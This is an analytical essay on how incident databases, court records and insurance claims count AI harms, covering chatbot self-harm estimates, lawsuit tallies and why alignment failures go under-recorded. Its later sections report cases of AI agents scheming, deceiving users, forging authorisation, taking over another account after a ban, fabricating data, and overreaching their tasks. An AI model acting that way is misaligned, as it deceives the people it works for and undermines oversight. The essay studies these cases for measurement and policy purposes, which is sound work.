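In an invented example, a developer releases a faulty model update, and 40,000 people use it through 20 firms. It harms 400 of them, or 1 per cent. The press covers the episode as one story. Thirty users sue the firms separately, and every firm faces at least one suit. Each firm's insurer combines the suits against it into one claim, for a total of 20 claims.

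If each harmed user counts as one event, the factors are:

| System | Users harmed | Reporting | Eligibility | Records per reported user | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident database | 400 | 100% | 100% | 1/400 | 1 incident |
| Courts | 400 | 7.5% | 100% | 1 | 30 lawsuits |
| Insurers | 400 | 7.5% | 100% | 2/3 | 20 claims |

If the 30 users join a single class action, the number of lawsuits falls from 30 to 1, although the same people were hurt in the same way. If the suits stay separate but the policies' aggregation clauses treat each suit as a separate claim, the insurers count 30 claims instead of 20. If one group policy covers all the firms and treats the update as a single occurrence, the insurer counts one claim.

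These changes could easily mislead someone comparing two years. If an identical update the next year led to a single class action, the number of lawsuits would fall by 97 per cent. If the second update harmed 4,000 users, the harm would be ten times greater, but there might still be only one incident and one lawsuit.

### The totals in late 2026

In mid-November 2026, the newest report on the front page of the AI Incident Database (AIID) belonged to incident 1828. Around the same time, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many. Some of the difference exists because the two databases have different eligibility rules. One AIM entry from November is a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and AIID editors presume that forecasts are out of scope. Duplicates also inflate AIM's total.

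*Whose Risks Count?* gives a better count of the distinct events in the databases. It screened out AIM's hazards, merged duplicates and counted later lawsuits as part of the original incident. That left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 2,872 were in the AIID or AIAAIC and 6,129 were only in AIM.

Counts of lawsuits also differ. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* examined 411 distinct AI cases from a litigation database at George Washington University and found that 173 of them involved generative or frontier AI and began between 2023 and 2025. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re counted more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI from 2020 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). The longer period explains only a small part of the gap, because filings were much rarer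 in the early years. Gallagher Re may have used a broader definition. Almost 12 per cent of its cases were patent disputes, which an AIID editor would often have no reason to record.

There seems to be no comparable public total for insurance claims.

The OECD points out on AIM's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is a useful correction to alarming charts, but the volume of AI news is the wrong denominator for a harm rate. If journalists write more about product launches and stock prices, the share can fall even when AI is hurting more people.

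### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate exposure and harm separately. They start with a *monitoring question*, which specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful events to count, and over what period. For each quantity, they look first for a direct measurement. If there is none, they combine indirect measurements, and if that fails, they ask experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate.

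Their main example is conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They compare how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 involved the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

The first step was to search the incident databases for a minimum estimate of frequency. A language model found two matching AIID incidents in 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 in 2025. Of those 12, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests and three were composite stories about many people. The model estimated that the incidents contained 2 instances of harm in total for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

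Two of the composites account for nearly all of that increase. One concerned chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other harms. The other was an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. That number is closer to a measure of exposure, because a user who mentions suicide and receives a good answer has not suffered the harm in the question. The figure of 10,014 is therefore not a reliable lower bound, although Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as one.

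AIM had eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After removing duplicates and composites by hand, the researchers were left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. If four cases fell at random, each equally likely to be in either year, there would be a 31 per cent chance of three or more falling in 2025, so this increase could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
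|---|---|---|---|
| AIID matches | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID harm count | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| AIM matches | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
| AIM cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated exposure (all such conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

The last two rows come from indirect measurements. Mengesha and colleagues took published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that 18 per cent were in the United States, and scaled up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services. This gave about 34 million US chatbot users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied an OpenAI estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

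To estimate harm from exposure, they assumed that ChatGPT's default model gave a bad response in 60 per cent of these conversations until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. They applied the same shares to other chatbots.

The harm rate therefore fell from 2.4/4, or 60 per cent, to 4/12, or 33 per cent, although total harm rose by two-thirds. The second rate is 0.56 times the first. (The paper prints the division as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, but its answer of 0.55 is about right.) Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per unit of exposure falls. In a simulation that allowed for errors in the estimates, "mitigating" got 58.6 per cent of the weight, "unclassifiable" 31.6 per cent, and "escalating", in which exposure and the harm rate both rise, 9.8 per cent.

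### Testing the assumptions behind the fall

Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the assumed share of bad responses. The fall in the harm rate is therefore the assumed fall in that share, averaged over the year, and errors in the exposure estimate barely affect it. If conversations about suicide were only half as common among users in 2024 as in 2025, exposure and harm in 2024 would both halve. Harm would then have grown by a factor of 3.3 instead of 1.7, but the 2024 harm rate would still be 60 per cent. The simulation does not reflect this because it varies harm and exposure independently.

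It matters how well the shares of 60, 20 and 8 per cent describe real conversations. They draw on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports results from more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. The August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 77 per cent of them, and the October version in 91 per cent. Those scores imply bad responses in 23 and 9 per cent of the tests, close to the assumed 20 and 8 per cent.

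OpenAI deliberately chose conversations likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 could therefore be far too high. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations, the figure would be 400,000. The harm rate would still fall by the same proportion if the tests overstated every model's failure rate by the same factor.

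The 60 per cent figure for GPT-4o, the earlier model, is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's other results. Clinicians compared responses to difficult conversations and found that the October version of GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. That reduction would put GPT-4o's rate at about 19 per cent if October's was 9 per cent, or October's at about 29 per cent if GPT-4o's was 60 per cent. The clinicians and the automated test probably used different conversations and standards, so neither calculation is reliable, but they show how much the result depends on which numbers one combines.

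The table below shows the harm rate recalculated with these alternatives, assuming that about 45 per cent of the relevant conversations in 2025 took place by the end of July, 20 per cent in August and September, and 35 per cent from October. This split roughly follows the growth in users.

| Assumed share of bad responses (to July 2025; August and September; from October) | 2024 rate | 2025 rate | Ratio |
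|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues: 60%; 20%; 8% | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |
| Clinicians' improvement applied to 60%, with no change before October: 60%; 60%; 29% | 60% | 49% | 0.82 |
| Automated scores, with GPT-4o inferred from the clinicians' comparison: 18.8%; 23%; 9% | 18.8% | 16.2% | 0.86 |

The harm rate falls in every row, but in the last two it falls by less than a fifth and total harm grows about 2.5 times. Two more tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also suggest a smaller improvement than the assumed fall from 20 to 8 per cent, which is a reduction of 60 per cent. Between August and October, failures fell from 12.6 to 6.7 per cent in a test about users' intent to harm themselves, and from 19.5 to 11 per cent in a test about instructions for self-harm. Both are reductions of less than half.

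OpenAI also estimates that bad responses in real conversations about self-harm and suicide fell by 65 per cent as it introduced the new model and other safeguards. That is better evidence of a decline than any test, although OpenAI has an interest in the result and says that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for such rare events.

Other chatbots may not have improved as ChatGPT did. If their rate stayed at 60 per cent and they handled 40 per cent of conversations throughout 2025, the overall rate for that year would be about 44 per cent. That would still be a fall, so Mengesha and colleagues are probably right that chatbots became safer per conversation, but there is much less reason to believe that the harm rate nearly halved.

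### Incidents per unit of use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly tries to find an equivalent of deaths per mile driven for frontier AI as a whole. It compares an index of incidents with an index of usage, both set to 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series:

- AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI
- lawsuits involving such systems
- OpenAI's figures for content notices, moderation actions and reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children
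- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports to the same centre

The usage index averages five series: Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, tokens (small chunks of text or other data) that models process, and businesses' spending on access to models. Spending counts double to balance the consumer figures.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80 per cent. The researchers recalculated this ratio leaving out one or two series at a time, and it fell in 44 of the 45 combinations. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, and the companies' own data for 2023 are too patchy to support a trend.

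This is a good test of whether one unusual series drives the result, but it cannot reveal a bias that affects most series. In the formula above, the incident index still depends on reporting, eligibility and records per event. If a falling share of failures reaches the press or the courts, the ratio will fall even if AI is no safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges that, as AI becomes routine, journalists may no longer cover failures that would once have been news. The researchers suspect that this effect is much larger than the extra coverage that comes with public interest in AI.

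The AIID also depends on human editors. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that they added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. The editors could not easily have increased their output nineteenfold in two years to match the growth in usage, regardless of what happened to the harm rate.

The company figures partly measure how hard a company looks for misuse. A ban may also prevent harm, so a company that improves its safeguards could appear to have more incidents. This would make the fall in the ratio look smaller than it was.

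Estimates of frequency also depend heavily on the denominator. Business spending grew 25-fold while AIID incidents roughly doubled, so incidents per dollar fell by 91 per cent. But most recorded incidents involve consumers, who do not account for that spending. The only comparison within one company is between OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages from 2024 to 2025. The moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12 per cent.

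The researchers call their conclusion directional and warn against reading more into three annual data points. Their data support the claim that usage has grown faster than recorded incidents. The data are weaker evidence that AI has become safer per use, and they do not measure whether incidents have become more severe.

### Why overlap does not reveal the hidden total

Ecologists use *capture-recapture* to estimate how many animals they have not seen. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch another 100 and find marks on 50. Since half of the second catch is marked, they infer that they marked half of the fish in the lake, and so that it contains about 200. In general, the estimated total is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number caught both times.

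Capture-recapture methods estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between two databases. They assume that being in one database does not make an event more likely to be in the other, and that every event has some chance of being in each. Databases that rely on the press break both assumptions.

Suppose AI causes 1,000 harmful events and newspapers report 200 of them. Two databases each pick up half of the reported events at random, so each has 100, and about 50 appear in both. The capture-recapture formula estimates the total as 100 × 100 / 50, or 200, which is the number of events the newspapers reported. The other 800 had no chance of entering either database, so the overlap contains no information about them.

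The estimate may be wrong even for events the press reported. Famous events are likely to enter both databases, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Missed matches make it too high. If a researcher recognised only 25 of the 50 shared events, the estimate would double to 400. Keeping uncertain matches separate, as *Whose Risks Count?* does, would also raise the estimate. Because the errors can go either way, the estimate is not a reliable minimum.

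If lawsuits were added as a third list, the lists would still depend on each other, because journalists find many AI incidents in court filings and publicity about one case can lead other victims to sue.

Researchers in other fields have more elaborate models for sources that overlap in this way. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that existing records include between 62 and 81 per cent of deaths on that route. Its model allows for common causes, such as severe incidents being more likely to appear in several sources. The paper warns that some dependence may remain, and that the overlap will look too small if a database lists only the first few sources that reported an event.

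The method may be more useful inside a company, where engineers can set up separate logs of the same AI agents. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) proposes six conditions for using it on incomplete logs, though all of its data are synthetic.

### When a trend survives the bias

Incomplete records can still show a trend. If reporting, eligibility and records per event stay the same between two periods, records grow by the same proportion as harm. For example, a database that contains 3 per cent of events in both periods can show that harm has doubled. Dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure gives the change in the harm rate.

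US crash reports come closest to meeting these conditions. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes involving automated driving in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that these vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles.

This comparison is imperfect because one crash can generate several reports, the regulator amended its reporting order in 2025, and the 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator. But if driving had not become safer, some combination of these problems would have to explain a fall of about 40 per cent. Operators usually know about their crashes and face fines for failing to report them, so a sudden drop in reporting is unlikely, and an error in the mileage is the more serious possibility.

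Trends in news-based databases are less dependable. The OECD changed AIM's method in November 2024, near the end of the first year in the self-harm comparison, so the change may explain some of the rise from 8 to 77 matches. AIM can also count a story several times if it stays in the news for months, as happened with Raine's death.

Editors' research interests can create apparent trends too. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton says that reports of AI-generated election videos led him to search the local press and work backwards. Some of the other new entries describe events from years earlier. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurred in a particular place or period.

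*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses a statistical model that accounts for reporting delays and draws on Google search trends to try to separate a real rise in risk from a burst of publicity. This should help when a film or a product launch draws attention to an old problem. It is less helpful when the harm itself causes the publicity, because searches and incidents then rise together, and the model could attribute part of a real increase to publicity.

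The two counts of generative AI lawsuits differ greatly in size, but both grew quickly between 2023 and 2025, about threefold in the George Washington University data and 3.8-fold in Gallagher Re's. Because both counts rose sharply, the growth in filings is probably real. Harm may not have grown as fast, since both counts would also rise if lawyers became more willing to bring such cases.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems when a harm is very common or too private for anyone to report. Sexual deepfakes are now common enough for a population survey to detect. Conversations about suicide mostly stay between the user and the chatbot, so only the company that runs it can measure how often they go wrong.

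## How the mismatch distorts priorities among alignment failures

Incident databases, court records and insurance claims each imply an order of priority for AI failures. Alignment failures rank near the bottom in most of them. That may be partly because they are rare, but it is also because the records capture them poorly.

### Why alignment failures leave few records

An alignment failure is a kind of cause, but most of the records sort events by harm. A patient who sues over a pharmacy chatbot's error can win, and an insurer can pay the claim, without anyone finding out whether the error came from sycophancy or from confusing two tablets.

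Many alignment failures do no harm. If a coding agent lies to its user about having tested a program, and the user notices, there is nothing to report under the EU's AI Act and no loss to sue over. Failures during testing are even less visible. Of the AIID incidents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative has classified, only 2 per cent happened before deployment. In September 2025, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published experiments on *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers or users do not share. AIM's software classified news of this work as a hazard or as background, according to the OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025). This is correct under the OECD's definitions, since the experiments hurt nobody.

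Sorting incidents by cause helps only if misalignment is one of the causes listed. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) derives six mechanisms from more than 200 AIID incidents. Three are intentional (harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems) and three are unintentional (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from using a system in the wrong setting). The intentions are those of developers, users and attackers. A model that deceived its user for reasons of its own would probably go under "AI failures", along with ordinary errors and bias. Hoffmann also assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, because outsiders can rarely see how a company made its decisions.

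The MIT causal taxonomy comes closer to identifying alignment failures, because a coder can record that the AI caused an outcome and that the outcome was intentional. A researcher looking for alignment failures might reasonably search for that combination. The search would return the Arup fraud, a case of misuse in which criminals used deepfakes, because the MIT classifier gave it both labels. The classifier labelled the Replit database deletion unintentional, so the search would miss that possible alignment failure.

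### How small the alignment category is

The MIT domain taxonomy has a subdomain for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. It is part of a wider domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which accounted for 22 per cent of incidents in an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The malicious actors domain accounted for 35 per cent, or 426 incidents, of which 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

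These figures imply a total of about 1,200 incidents, with roughly 270 in the safety domain. The tracker's written commentary gives no number for conflicting goals, but another page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes the "overwhelming majority" of the safety domain to lack of capability or robustness. If that means at least 90 per cent, the domain's other subdomains, including conflicting goals, together account for at most about 27 incidents, or about 2 per cent of the database.

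Malicious actors probably do account for a large share of incidents, at least of those in the AIID. The MIT classifier put their share at 57 per cent for 2025. The *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) used different categories and reached a similar result, classifying 81 of 133 incidents from May to November 2025 as misuse (61 per cent), 36 as unreliable outputs, seven as supply chain problems and the remaining nine under other categories.

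The small share for alignment is much weaker evidence. A classifier can recognise a deepfake scam from a newspaper article, but an article about a misbehaving agent seldom explains why the agent misbehaved. Without that explanation, "lack of capability" is the natural default for both human reviewers and classifiers.

A category's share of incidents can also fall while the number of incidents in it rises. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that lack of capability made up a shrinking proportion of incidents between 2021 and 2025, while fraud and manipulation made up a growing one. Suppose a database has 50 incidents of each kind in one year, and a few years later has 60 for lack of capability and 240 for fraud and manipulation. The share for lack of capability falls from 50 to 20 per cent, although the number of such incidents has risen.

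### Who causes the million-dollar losses

Malicious actors also seem to cause most of the expensive incidents. The insurance broker Gallagher, citing the MIT tracker's page on severe incidents, states that incidents with direct financial losses above $1 million have increased steadily since late 2022 and that malicious actors account for the overwhelming majority of them.

The written findings on that page describe the growth of fraud and of intentionally caused incidents but do not mention $1 million. Readers can filter an interactive chart by severity, so Gallagher presumably got its result from the chart. The claim is plausible, but it depends on severity ratings from a language model, and MIT's human reviewers agreed little about severity.

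A count of incidents above $1 million does not measure how much each one cost. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was about 59 times the size of the Arup fraud, but the count would give each of them at most one entry. It might exclude the settlement entirely, since a settlement may not qualify as a "direct" loss.

Fraud also stands out in such a count because its cost is easy to see. A victim knows how much money left the account, and the police may announce the figure. If an agent corrupts a company's records, staff may spend months repairing them and never add up the cost. Paige Cheasley, who leads Gallagher's technology practice in Canada, says it can be "tricky to attribute losses directly to AI" when it is only one part of a larger problem.

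### Collecting cases of disobedience and deception

Existing databases miss most of this behaviour, so several groups have begun to look for it directly. The largest published collection comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts in which people shared screenshots or links showing what an AI system had done.

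They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap language model discarded nearly 95 per cent of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot in which a mundane explanation was less plausible than misalignment or concealment. Merging duplicates among the 895 posts that scored 5 or higher left 698 incidents.

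In one case, a user barred an agent from the chat service Discord, and the agent took over another agent's account to keep posting. In another, Claude wrote itself a message authorising the release of a website, acted on it, and then claimed the message had come from the user.

The scoring was fairly consistent, with a weighted kappa on 52 test posts of 0.70 between two human experts and 0.77 between Claude and the experts' combined score. But 516 of the 698 incidents (74 per cent) had the minimum score of 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more. "Scheming-related" also includes disobedience without any concealment, so it would be a mistake to quote the total as 698 cases of scheming.

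The most harmful incidents in the collection are not the ones with the best evidence of misalignment. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The damage was modest, but the agent took several steps towards its goal, and its owner later shared instructions that did not seem designed to provoke such behaviour.

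By contrast, a Google coding tool erased a user's entire drive, including years of photographs, after the user asked it to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe this as a misinterpretation, which sounds like a lack of ability. They acknowledge that the more severe harms in their data are hard to attribute to scheming. Ranking the incidents by harm would therefore put probable mistakes above the clearest case of an agent working against a person.

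Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Increased discussion of scheming therefore does not explain the rise. Wider use of agents might, since several new agent products came out during those months and nobody knows how many conversations went normally.

Later figures are less steady. The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's number, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). So June's total was probably well below the 319 incidents from February and March. Either the rise had reversed for a while or the observatory had changed how it counts.

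These hundreds of cases almost disappear in general databases. AIM recorded the study as one incident, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), and listed "Economic/Property" as its only type of harm. The July update became one more entry, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Because of how its software groups news stories, AIM has three entries for Adam Raine's death and two for about 1,000 reported cases of agents misbehaving. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AIID.

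*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found 18 of them in its own tests of what models can do, 24 in public documents, and two in information that companies shared anonymously. It excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

METR scores each case on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and on deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. It ignores the size of the harm and bases its tiers on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and five involved steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring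 could have caught all 44 cases.

The list suits readers who want to know how close agents are to escaping control, but it cannot show which developer's models behave worst. Twenty-one of the 44 cases come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models. A company that disclosed nothing would appear only if METR tested its models or another source reported their misbehavior.

Both collections could also exaggerate the problem. People post dramatic screenshots more readily than dull ones, some screenshots may be fake, and a researcher who searches for deception will find things that resemble it.

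### Hijacked agents and rogue agents in insurance

Causes sometimes matter more in insurance than in incident databases, although the relevant causes differ. The matrix by Leung and colleagues codes the publicly stated coverage of 26 insurance products and exclusions, with separate rows for goal hijacking and rogue agents. In goal hijacking, an attacker changes an agent's goal, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. A rogue agent departs from its intended role, which can happen without an outsider telling it to.

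| | Goal hijacking | Rogue agents |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 7 | 5 |
| Silent | 1 | 2 |
| Excluded | 2 | 3 |
| No position | 16 | 16 |
| Standard cyber insurance | Affirmative | No position |

The last row has the largest practical effect, because many businesses already have cyber insurance and few have bought a special AI policy. Cyber policies were developed to cover attacks by intruders. If an agent empties a company's account because a hacker planted instructions, the loss resembles the claims insurers already handle, but the policy may not cover the same loss if the agent acted on its own initiative and there was no intruder.

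The rows differ by only two affirmative products, but they suggest that a business could find the more alignment-like failure harder to insure. The business might also have to prove which failure happened. If the agent's logs are missing, the business has a reason to argue that somebody hijacked the agent, and the insurer would then record a successful claim as an attack.

### An invented ranking

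Suppose a legislator's adviser gathers a year of records for one country to rank three types of AI failure: deepfake fraud, fabricated output, and agents that exceed their instructions. The figures below are invented, and "money paid" means payments by insurers and defendants.

| Failure type | Database entries | Lawsuits | Money paid | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | 300 (1st) | 10 (2nd) | $40 million (1st) | A large company collapses (3rd) |
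| Fabricated output | 100 (2nd) | 80 (1st) | $8 million (3rd) | False medical advice kills dozens (2nd) |
| Agent exceeding its instructions | 10 (3rd) | 2 (3rd) | $20 million (2nd) | An agent disables vital infrastructure and thousands die (1st) |

The failures rank in a different order in each of the four columns. Deepfake fraud ranks first in the incident database because the stories are vivid and a loss is easy to report, but it produces few lawsuits because victims can rarely find the criminals. Fabricated output ranks first for lawsuits because the company that ran the chatbot is easy to identify, though most of the claims are small. Agents rank second for money only because one company paid $19 million over a deleted database. Without that payment, they would rank last in every column except the one for worst outcome.

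Averaging the ranks would not solve the adviser's problem. Deepfake fraud would average 1.75, fabricated output 2 and agents 2.25, so agents, the failure with the worst possible outcome, would come last. This is because three of the columns are about recorded events and only one is about the future. Adding two more columns about the future could reverse the order.

The adviser could instead multiply the size of the worst outcome by its probability, but the records provide very little evidence about that probability. Suppose an agent disaster would kill 5,000 people. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected toll is five deaths a year. If it is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is one death every 20 years. The probability of five years without a disaster is 99.5 per cent in the first case and 99.995 per cent in the second, so a clean five-year record barely helps to choose between two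 estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

The three types also overlap. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a coding agent that repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault, then invented data to make the repair look real. It told its user that it did so "so you'd stop being angry". An incident coder might well file this under fabricated output. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of its motive, because a model can invent reasons too. But if the explanation was right, an alignment failure would have been counted in another category.

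### A legal category that does not wait for harm

One provision of California's SB 53 avoids much of this problem by requiring frontier developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues note that such a clause determines whether an event can be reportable before harm occurs. They found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries have such systems.

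The provision is also practical because it refers to "deceptive techniques", so the developer has to examine what the model did but need not prove its intent. It excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception. A model's tampering with its developer's monitoring during an ordinary coding test could therefore qualify, whereas AIID editors would usually leave out a failure that occurred only in testing.

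However, few of the known cases would meet the definition. Some of the incidents posted on X involved disobedience without deception. In others, agents mostly deceived their users or other agents, but the provision covers only deception of the developer. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. That would be hard to show for most of METR's cases, in which no agent managed to disable its monitors.

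With a high threshold, the state avoids receiving many reports about agents that lied about running a test, but it loses most of the early warning that a category based on behaviour could provide. The developer would also be the first to judge whether its own model was deceptive, and would be more comfortable calling the incident a software fault.

### Who actually uses the counts

Alignment researchers could object that this mismatch does not affect their work. AI laboratories choose alignment problems mainly by testing models and reasoning about how a capable system could cause a disaster, without waiting for incidents to accumulate in the AIID.

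Researchers working with Anthropic described simulations in which agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts. They wrote that these were "not real-world incidents" but treated them as early warnings. A developer that waited for real victims before studying such behaviour would be acting irresponsibly.

Tests have weaknesses that real incidents could help to correct. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and that an artificial scenario may encourage the bad behaviour it is meant to detect. Tests also cannot show how common a behaviour is in ordinary use. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a LessWrong post, proposes searching real conversations for the worst examples and calculating what fraction involve scheming. A developer could do this with its own logs but would learn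 little from the AIID, so the objection mostly holds for laboratories.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative built its tracker partly because inconsistent databases were of limited use to policymakers. Gallagher presents the tracker to businesses deciding what insurance to buy. John Farley, a Gallagher managing director, divides AI risk into criminals using AI as a weapon and AI "not performing as intended", and says cyber insurers generally cover the first. An alignment failure would fall into the second group, along with biased data and declining accuracy. Insurers that price policies from past losses will pay most attention to failures that have already cost them money.

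Hoffmann gives the clearest example of policy advice drawn from incident data. She finds that harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capability, since many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. She therefore criticises policies that use computing power as a measure of danger. Her argument is sound for wrongful arrests, biased hiring and the other harms common in the AIID. It is weaker against rules like SB 53, which apply to the most powerful models because legislators fear disasters that have not happened yet. The absence of such disasters from a database cannot show that the rules target the wrong systems.

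SB 53 also shows that legislators do not simply follow counts of past incidents, which would not have led California to a provision on models deceiving their developers. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy institute, likewise assessed the agent breakouts of summer 2026 by what the agents did. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the breakouts at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk, citing deception, manipulation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources.

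The distortion is likely to be greatest among people who have little information beyond incident charts, including many businesses, journalists and voters. They can reasonably conclude from those charts that deepfake fraud is a common problem that deserves money and attention now. But most of the charts would look much the same if alignment failures were common, so people cannot conclude from them that such failures are rare.

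## Ways to make the records comparable

An official who wants to know how often chatbots injure people has to combine records that editors, regulators, courts and insurers made for other purposes. There are three main ways to make that easier. The record-keepers could all adopt one definition of an incident. Someone could translate between their categories. Or they could use the same identifier for the same event and otherwise keep their own records.

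### One definition for everyone

A single definition would have to serve several purposes at once. If it included near misses, companies might have to report every wrong answer that a pharmacist caught. If it required serious injury, the AIID would lose its near misses.

A shared scale would be easier to agree on than a shared threshold. The OECD's 2025 reporting framework has five severity levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. A regulator could require reports of "serious incidents" and "disasters" while a database accepted all five levels, and researchers could then see which events fell below the regulator's threshold. This would work only if people graded events consistently, and the two reviewers in MIT's pilot study agreed little about severity. An observable fact, such as whether someone was admitted to hospital, makes a better dividing line than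 the word "serious".

### Translating between schemes

A *crosswalk* is a table that translates the categories of one classification into those of another. Researchers can build one without anyone's permission. The OECD did something similar when it designed its framework. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) compares the fields in the AIID, AIM, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems and an OECD portal for product recalls. Of the 88 criteria in these four sources, only ten appeared in at least three.

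Crosswalks between classifications work well from narrow categories to broad ones but badly in the other direction. Suppose a database labels 100 incidents "economic/property". In ten of them AI damaged physical objects, in 30 it destroyed data, and in 60 it cost people money. An insurer using the standard US general liability form would count only the first ten as property damage. The insurer's category fits easily into the database's broader one, but someone would have to reread all 100 incidents to find those ten, because they all have the same label.

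### One identifier, separate fields

A shared identifier avoids translation, because each record-keeper describes the event in its own terms. Take the sixty patients whom the pharmacy's chatbot told to take the wrong dose, and suppose it happened in California. The joint record might look like this:

| Field | Who fills it in | Entry | Evidence status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Registry | No. 2026-0417: chatbot doubles doses, November 2026 | Confirmed by chat logs |
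| Model and version | Pharmacy | Chatbot release 3.2, built on another company's language model | Confirmed by the pharmacy |
| Mechanism | Pharmacy's engineers | Confused two tablet strengths after an update | Suspected; tests continue |
| Harm | Database editor | Overdoses, with nine hospital admissions | Admissions confirmed; other injuries alleged |
| People affected | Database editor | 60 | Minimum; others may not have noticed |
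| Exposure | Pharmacy | 1,500 conversations about the drug | Counted from logs |
| Reporting duty | Regulator | None under SB 53 | Regulator's decision |
| Causes of action | Legal researcher | Negligence and product liability, in three lawsuits | Alleged; no judgment |
| Policy line and trigger | Insurer | General liability; bodily injury in November 2026; one occurrence | The pharmacy disputes the count |

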